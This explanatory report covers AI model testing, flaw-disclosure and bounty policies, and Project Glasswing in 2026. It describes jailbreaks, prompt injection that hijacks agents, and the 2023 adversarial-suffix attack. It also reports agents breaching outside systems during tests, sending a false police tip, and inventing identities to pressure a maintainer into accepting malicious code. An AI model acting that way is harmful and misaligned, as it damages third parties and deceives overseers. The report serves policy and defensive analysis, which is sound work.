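Holding back the details was reasonable because publishing them would have given many attackers new methods. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder to find without AISI's access. Blocking one attack may also leave similar ones working, which is why Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after one of the jailbreaks.

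### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2 deals mainly with defending computer systems and creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 sets up a new process for testing unreleased models, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), not CAISI, has the central role.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to protect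 critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order rules out using any of this as authority for a compulsory licence.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

The order classifies the measuring process but not the framework, which contains the rules for taking part, so policymakers and others expected to read it. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. An official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and other companies saw the framework at a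 meeting on 4 August. People who weren't invited still didn't know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The framework should contain the rules on nondisclosure and on what the government may do with a model it receives. A month with an unreleased model that is good at finding security flaws would help the NSA with espionage as well as defence, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the rules allow the agency to keep the flaws it finds secret.

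高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they would not test open-weight models for now. If that is still the policy, it leaves out the models that most need testing before release, because developers can't recall them afterward.

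Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model endangers national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using.

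Another objection is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to act as independent assessors, and NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. The centres could catch technical errors, but their reports would probably be classified too, so the public would have to trust them without being able to check their work.

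### Testing without handing over the data

Some of the secrecy exists because each side has material it wants to keep from the other. A company doesn't want its model's weights on a government computer, and an agency may not want a company to see its test questions, because the company could train the model to pass. In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this sort of problem. NIST's *Announcement* describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential.

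OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets a researcher analyse data without seeing it or getting a copy (Collins, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). Usually, the owner keeps the data on its own computer. The researcher writes a program and sends it to the owner, who checks that it won't reveal anything it shouldn't. The program then runs on the owner's computer, and only the answer goes back to the researcher.

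Testing a model is harder because both sides may have secrets. Suppose an agency has 200 questions about attacking power stations and a company has an unreleased model. Both could encrypt their material and send it to a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside. The model would answer the questions there, a program that both had approved would mark the answers, and each side would receive only the score, say 130 out of 200. This example illustrates the general idea, since CAISI and OpenMined have not published a finished method.

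If it works, more people could test models, including university researchers whom companies would never trust with the weights. The results could also be easier to publish, because publishing a score of 130 would not reveal the questions or the model. Someone would still have to prove that the company had supplied the model it planned to release and not a weaker one.

A test that returns one number would be much less useful for finding weaknesses. Testers in 2025 depended on seeing how the safeguards worked, and they changed their attacks in response to the filters' scores. CAISI would not have found the attack on ChatGPT Agent with a test that returned one number.

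### What the American and British institutes publish

In December 2024, the US and British institutes jointly published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with results for each area they had tested and a longer technical paper. It is one of the US institute's few detailed public evaluations of an American model. The institute's more recent published evaluations are mostly of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, rated the model the most capable from a Chinese company at the time of its release. NIST published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

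CAISI probably published its evaluations of the Chinese models because it owed nobody confidentiality. The companies had released the models as open weights, so CAISI could download them without signing anything. These evaluations probably don't count towards the 40 or more that CAISI had completed by May, since NIST's figure covers testing under the agreements. Readers can therefore learn very little about the results of the private evaluations from the published ones.

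In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. CAISI still released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, on 17 July. The assessment (NIST, 2026) includes a chart of leading American and Chinese models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If a Chinese model solved half of a set of tasks, an American model 400 points ahead would solve about 91%. The chart gives the public some information about American models' abilities, but not about how well their safeguards hold up.

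The British institute publishes more. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing language models, which other researchers can use to repeat its methods. Its December 2026 report on breaking into a simulated company network named the OpenAI models it tested and gave their results. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training. Its annual budget is about eight times the US centre's $10 million.

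But AISI treats weaknesses in safeguards much as CAISI does. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but leaves the findings to the companies' posts. AISI has mostly been open about what models can do and how to measure it, but less open about how to get past a particular company's defences.

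### Whether secrecy buys access

People who defend private reporting argue that companies would share much less if they expected the results to be published. Participation is voluntary, so a company embarrassed by a report could stop sending models. The access companies gave in 2025 fits this argument. Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated findings, and the government testers had documents that would be extremely useful to an attacker.

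The evidence that companies demand silence in return is weaker. AISI publishes far more than the US centre, yet OpenAI still let AISI read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors five months after the joint report on o1. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also argued for a stronger CAISI at the centre of federal testing. According to the available reports, government officials, not the companies, ordered the pause in June.

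British testers have lost access at least once. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, though AISI was to receive it later. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, so the decision may have had nothing to do with AISI's habit of publishing. The delay still meant that AISI could not find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

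Companies have also begun to offer deep access to evaluators who intend to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four such evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI said it made the agreements partly because of its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies choose these evaluators and can limit or end their access, whereas a government tester that published its results would be harder to replace with a friendlier one.

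The main objection to private testing is that outsiders can't judge a conclusion drawn from more than 40 evaluations when they have seen few of them. The public knows about the ChatGPT Agent flaws because OpenAI had fixed them and was willing to describe them. If companies announce only the weaknesses they have repaired, the published cases won't show how many remain. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly criticized the August framework, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules".

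Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts AI testing with American car safety tests, in which government researchers crash cars and publish the results. The comparison is limited because a detailed account of a jailbreak can help an attacker, while crash results don't help anyone attack other drivers. CAISI could avoid this problem by publishing a short record when a company releases a model, giving the date of its tests, the risks it examined, the number of serious weaknesses it found and the number the company fixed. The record wouldn't explain how to exploit anything. It might help attackers choose which models to target, but it would also give companies a reason to fix more before launch.

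Such a record would also make political interference easier to notice, because few people could spot a change to a report that only the company and the White House see. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and critics feared that someone might alter or soften its findings to please the industry. Supporters of the new arrangement thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

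## Reporting flaws in AI systems: bounties, legal protection and company incidents

Government testers work under an agreement with the company whose model they attack, and the company may switch off the system that would otherwise ban them. Most people who find a flaw in an AI system have no such agreement. A graduate student who finds that a chatbot reveals other customers' messages might earn a few thousand dollars and public credit for reporting it. But her tests probably broke the company's terms of use, so she might also lose her account or hear from the company's lawyers. How the company responds depends largely on what it promised beforehand, and many AI companies have made no promises to people who report flaws.

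### What AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from makers of frontier models to small app developers. They took the names from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' own websites. Their data run to August 2025. For 96 companies, or 36%, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran bug bounties and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than an email address.

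The researchers divided the 168 policies they found into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers took 422 passages from these and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One of them then labelled the rest alone.

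Those 48 companies are 18% of the sample, but the share was 48% among companies that make their own models. Seven companies, including Tripadvisor, refused AI reports outright. The largest group, 115 companies, took reports but did not mention AI, though they might still accept a report about it. Cursor, a coding assistant, had no terms on AI flaws, but its maker had patched one that let planted text run programs through the assistant. Someone who finds a flaw cannot know in advance whether such a company will accept a report, and may get no answer. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier team that told several companies about an attack on their language software. Most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

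The table gives the number of policies that expressly accept or exclude some common kinds of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
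| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies seem most willing to hear about flaws that expose data or threaten their own property, though the counts are small and are based on what companies wrote, not on how they treat the reports they receive. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

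### Why jailbreaks fall outside the rules

Companies wrote their bounty rules for bugs like the one in the image library. An engineer can open the file that triggers the bug, watch the program crash, write a patch and close the report. The danger is also obvious, because an attacker could send the same file to someone else.

Google says one reason it excludes jailbreaks from its bounties is that the person who types one is usually the only one who sees the answer. It adds that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other companies object that they cannot reproduce the behaviour consistently or that the model is behaving as expected. OpenAI argued that such problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Cost is probably a consideration too, because if a company paid for every wording that worked, a finder could rephrase one jailbreak and collect many times.

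Prompt injection exploits much the same weakness in the model, but ten of the 14 policies that mention it accept reports of it. The difference is that prompt injection has a victim. If planted text makes another person's AI agent forward her email, the stolen email proves the harm.

Google's argument is weak when the answer itself is dangerous, because someone who gets instructions for growing a pathogen may harm people after the conversation ends. The rules also leave out much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably overrepresents the problems journalists notice. The researchers want companies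 to track these problems through a separate channel, but do not argue that they should pay for every offensive answer. Eight of the 264 companies, including OpenAI, already offered such a channel without a reward.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI has since begun to pay for some problems with model behaviour, and now runs three programmes with very different terms.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Notable condition |
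|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Good reports earn a bonus |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | A hijack must work at least half the time |
| Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat biological safeguards | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |

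OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that the top payment of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with a clear recommended fix.

The 50% rule keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on behaviour they cannot reproduce, but attackers can succeed with less reliable attacks. If 1,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions, an attack that works 30% of the time hijacks about 300 of them, yet the person who finds it earns no bounty under the rule. The government testers' attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case.

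OpenAI wants the most dangerous jailbreaks reported to it privately. In July 2026, it turned a temporary contest on biological risks into a permanent programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI raised its security bounties on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. OpenAI also promised to make up the difference for people it had paid in the previous 30 days. The base limit for exceptional findings, which OpenAI had earlier raised from $20,000 to $100,000,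 did not change.

The rest of the headline figure comes from multipliers. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a bonus for researchers in the highest loyalty tier. The total of $171,925 implies that the loyalty bonus is another 1.15. The same multipliers raise a $30,000 base to about $51,577, the amount in OpenAI's own example of a flaw that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click, which would previously have earned $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

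The old rates were low for the flaws researchers reported. Researchers at Parameter Labs got $5,000 for one that let them read private chats. But the increase also widens the pay gap between the programmes. Reporting a flaw that allows an account takeover can now pay nearly seven times as much as the best report of a hijacked agent, so researchers who work for the money will mostly look for conventional flaws. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, which may help some researchers.

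### What a finder gives up

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bounty, launched in April 2023, required researchers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until the company's security team authorised their release. A confidentiality rule with no deadline prevents researchers from publishing even if the company does nothing. OpenAI also requires people who report security incidents separately from the bounty to share the information "unconditionally", which on a plain reading means they can't attach a publication date.

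The loyalty bonus may have a similar effect without any clause, because a researcher who has spent two years reaching the top tier has more to lose from a dispute with OpenAI over when to publish.

OpenAI's policy (2025) is to assign CVE identifiers to ordinary software flaws that outsiders report in its products, publish the records and credit the finders. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It does not cover flaws that OpenAI finds through its routine internal security work, so readers can't tell from the public list how many flaws it found that way.

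Somebody who dislikes the terms can refuse the money and publish, but companies usually offer legal protection only to people who follow their rules.

### Safe harbour and its limits

In the 2025 study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. About 54 of the 264 companies, or a fifth, therefore had a policy that both mentioned AI and included such a clause. Many policies only tell researchers to obey all applicable laws, without naming any, which doesn't much help a student decide whether a test is legal.

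For people who test AI models, a safe harbour's protection from account bans may matter more day to day than its protection from lawsuits. A researcher who repeatedly asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions looks like someone who wants to use them, so an automated system may close the account mid-study.

Companies can fairly object to promising this protection to everyone, because anyone they catch misusing a system could claim to be a researcher. Registering testers in advance would address that objection, and OpenAI's biological programme works that way. But a company that approves testers can also exclude its critics. An independent body could approve them instead, using published criteria, and the company could still ban a registered tester who copied customers' data.

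One company's promise of legal protection doesn't bind anyone else. If a researcher tests an agent that browses the web, the agent may damage the website of a shop that has made no such promise. OpenAI requires tests that involve connections to third-party tools to comply with those third parties' terms.

A company also cannot give permission to break the criminal law. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher can commit an offence just by possessing them, even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few gave any guidance on this.

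### An attack published in 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that an automated search could find strings of text that, added to a request, made a chatbot comply when it would normally refuse. They ran the search on models with public weights, and some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, though with very uneven success.

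The researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about their findings before publishing the paper and the code. The companies could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could generate new ones, and there was no complete fix to wait for. The researchers argued that similar methods were already in the literature and that any determined team would have found this one.

Defenders quickly made use of the release. Because the strings looked like gibberish, some researchers built filters that flag improbable text. Others altered several copies of a request at random and compared the answers, since a small change often broke the attack. Later benchmarks for chatbot safeguards adopted the attack as a standard test. Researchers also soon published versions of the attack that produced readable text and got past the simplest filters.

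Much of the defensive work came from university groups with no access to the companies' systems, which is a good reason for the release. The code would not have needed to be public if the companies had built the defences themselves. The harm is harder to judge because nobody has counted how many people used the code to cause it. Chatbots in 2023 also knew less and could do less than current models, so an attacker gained less from a jailbreak. A comparable release now, against models that can break into a company network, would need a stronger justification.

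### Sending one report to every developer

Longpre and colleagues cite the 2023 attack as an example of a flaw that affects many systems at once. Someone who finds such a flaw normally has to report it to each developer separately, on forms that have little in common. Of the 12 forms they surveyed, OpenAI's security form had seven fields and one run by MITRE had 53. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the finder had used it (through a website, an app or a direct connection). Developers need those details to reproduce the problem. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about the reporter's plans to publish.

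FLARE-AI, their own system, is an eight-step web form that produces one report for many recipients. It opens with three yes-or-no questions.

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the first two answers determine whether the form treats the matter as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, meaning a condition that might lead to harm.
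2. The reporter gives contact details and identifies the affected system.
3. In the steps that follow, the reporter describes the flaw and its effects. The form asks only the questions that suit the type of report, and displays the developer's usage policies so that the reporter can point to the one the flaw violates. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
4. In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report or sends it on. The form suggests recipients from the earlier answers, and the reporter chooses among dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases.

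Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about a way to copy part of OpenAI's private models through its public interface. The reporter plans to publish within 30 days and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as the reporting channels. Other companies whose interfaces offer the same features would probably want to know too, and the reporter can add them in FLARE-AI with a few clicks.

By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, so thieves would find no central store of unfixed flaws. The recipients do keep copies, though, and each added recipient increases the risk of a leak. FLARE-AI also doesn't get the recipients to agree on a publication date, so one developer could publish before the others had fixed their models. A coordination centre with staff could check the report and negotiate a common embargo, as CERT/CC does for software. CERT/CC is one of the possible recipients,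 so a reporter could ask it to do this.

The bounty terms are also an obstacle, because a researcher who has promised one company to keep a flaw confidential may break that promise by sending the same report to its competitors. Safe-harbour clauses could solve this by expressly allowing researchers to warn other affected developers, which would put little burden on the companies.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers among them used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team changed the form. These tests show that people can complete the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

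### When a company's own agents cause the incident

In 2026, AI companies repeatedly had to decide whether to disclose that their agents had attacked other people's systems during training or testing. The company knows the most about such an incident but also has the most reason to keep quiet about it.

Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. Meta confirmed its incident in August, after the technology news site The Information had reported it, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular that had given the model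 internet access, and did not name the company whose systems the model had changed. Each developer had its own logs to examine, which may explain some of the seven-week gap. But all four heard at about the same time, so the companies' own choices probably explain much of the difference.

In most other cases, the public knows when the agent acted but not when the company found out. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Two weeks after that, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model, during a summer test by the UK AI Security Institute, had invented identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

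Some of the delay in disclosure comes from poor monitoring, since a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could have prompted an earlier response. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. By then, OpenAI had privately notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected.

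Outsiders found some of the incidents first. Transluce, an independent research lab, reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government archive on 28 May and 9 June. It could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, but said it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day, Transluce described a failed attack on the Education Department's civil rights office by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

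The security company Manifold has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in the subject, and it counts the delay from the harmful action, which the affected company may have noticed only later. But the median may also be too low, because the list leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed, and the summer 2026 incidents with the longest delays had not yet been disclosed when Manifold counted.

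Seventy days is less than the 90 that software makers commonly get, but the comparison is too favorable to the AI companies, because the victims of their incidents gain nothing from the wait. After an agent has broken into a server, the server's owner needs to know at once, to change passwords and look for damage. The public account can wait longer, particularly if it would reveal a vulnerability that the victim has not fixed.

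### Reputation and liability

A company that admits an incident can lose customers, and a victim's lawyers can quote the admission in court. If it waits and nobody else finds out, it avoids both. Meta's experience suggests that waiting is risky, because a company that confirms an incident only after the press reports it loses control of the timing and looks as if it had hoped to hide the incident. The risk grows as outsiders get better at detecting rogue agents.

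For that reason, the terms that outside testers sign affect other people too. Irregular knew about all four companies' breaches in July, but it depends on contracts with AI developers, which makes it hard for the firm to announce their failures even if those contracts allow it. Transluce could publish when it wanted. OpenAI is now giving it and other evaluators deeper access, which should help it find more, but outsiders have not seen the terms that will determine whether it stays as free to publish.

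The US government may set some rules for reporting. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for operators of banks, power grids and similar services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Legal protection for companies that report follows the same logic as safe harbour for researchers, but it could do far more harm to other people. If it covered the incident as well as the report, a business whose systems an agent had wrecked might be unable to claim compensation. A narrower rule would stop courts and regulators from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for the damage. It would also help if the standard required companies to state when the incident happened and when they learned of it. Without the second date, nobody can tell whether a company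 was slow to discover the incident or slow to report it.

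## Project Glasswing: giving selected defenders a head start

AI companies also find flaws in other people's software. By early 2026, Anthropic had a model that found them faster than programmers could fix them and could often write the exploits too. Selling the model to everyone would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it shared the model, Claude Mythos Preview, only with organisations it had chosen.

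### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code.

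Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to OpenSSF and its Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Only this $4 million in donations could pay people to check reports or write patches, because the credits could be spent only on Anthropic's own product.

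Partners had few obligations in return. They were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The programme at first restricted what partners could tell outsiders about their findings. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic loosened the rule amid this pressure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had also privately pressed for the change, because most of them were outside the programme while its members were finding flaws in banks' software.

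On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations if they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This would bring the total to roughly 200 organisations, any of which could leak a finding or lose control of an account.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for its limited release, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, all of which Mozilla had already patched. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The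 target lacked the sandbox that stops a web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so none of the 181 would have taken over a real user's machine without further work. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Bruce Schneier, one of the researchers behind *Taking Stock*, calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), by a critic of the programme, describes a run on cheap open-weight models that produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of them matched findings that Anthropic had showcased.

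This is a critic's own account of a small test, and it covers only finding flaws, so it mostly doesn't address Anthropic's worry about exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. But if cheap models can already find many of the same flaws, keeping those flaws secret protects people less than the launch announcement implied.

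### Proving that a secret finding exists

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. Describing the unpatched ones would have endangered users, so readers had to take Anthropic's claim of "thousands" largely on trust. To partly address this, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of some unpatched findings.

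A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The April post uses a version of SHA-3, which gives 56 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string or to make two different files with the same string.

One of the flaws described in the post was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets a cloud company run many customers' systems on one computer. The flaw let a customer's system write into the host computer's memory. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the product. They published the hash of a file containing a proof of concept and promised to publish the file once the disclosure process was over. Anyone can then compute the file's SHA-3 hash and compare it with the one published in April. If the two match, Anthropic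 had exactly that file in April.

Until then, the hash proves nothing about the contents. The researchers concede that the files could be empty. A hash can also reveal a secret if the file's contents are easy to guess. If a file contained only the words "buffer overflow in wolfSSL", an attacker could hash likely phrases until one matched. A long report with technical details and steps for reproducing the flaw is practically impossible to guess.

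Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of hashes for its open-source findings, with 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry and promises that the company will never remove a hash. If hashes could be removed, a dishonest company could post them for many doubtful findings and delete those that proved wrong. Anthropic does mark some entries as withdrawn, and if it does so before revealing a finding, outsiders see only the hash and a date and never learn what the finding was.

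The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared online. An outsider can be sure of a date only if someone other than Anthropic saved a copy. Alan Coopersmith saved the first totals by copying them to a public mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

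### Deadlines

Anthropic normally gives a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In April, it promised to reveal the file behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party, which allows another 45 days. But the April list omits the dates when Anthropic reported the flaws, so readers can't tell from it when each file is due. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings in the ledger that were past the 90-day deadline and still hidden.

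The deadlines will soon be much shorter. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

After a patch comes out, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details. In the earlier worked example, half the servers would still be vulnerable at that point. The wait also gives little protection against attackers with a good AI agent, who can usually work out the flaw from the patch.

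The shorter deadline depends on maintainers acting quickly. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which are likely to be the easier ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Claimed, confirmed and patched

Anthropic posted its first results on 22 May, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. There is no public list of these flaws, so the number is unverified. A few partners gave details. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier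 version with Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects more closely. The May figures in the table come from a chart that The Decoder (2026) described, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
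| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

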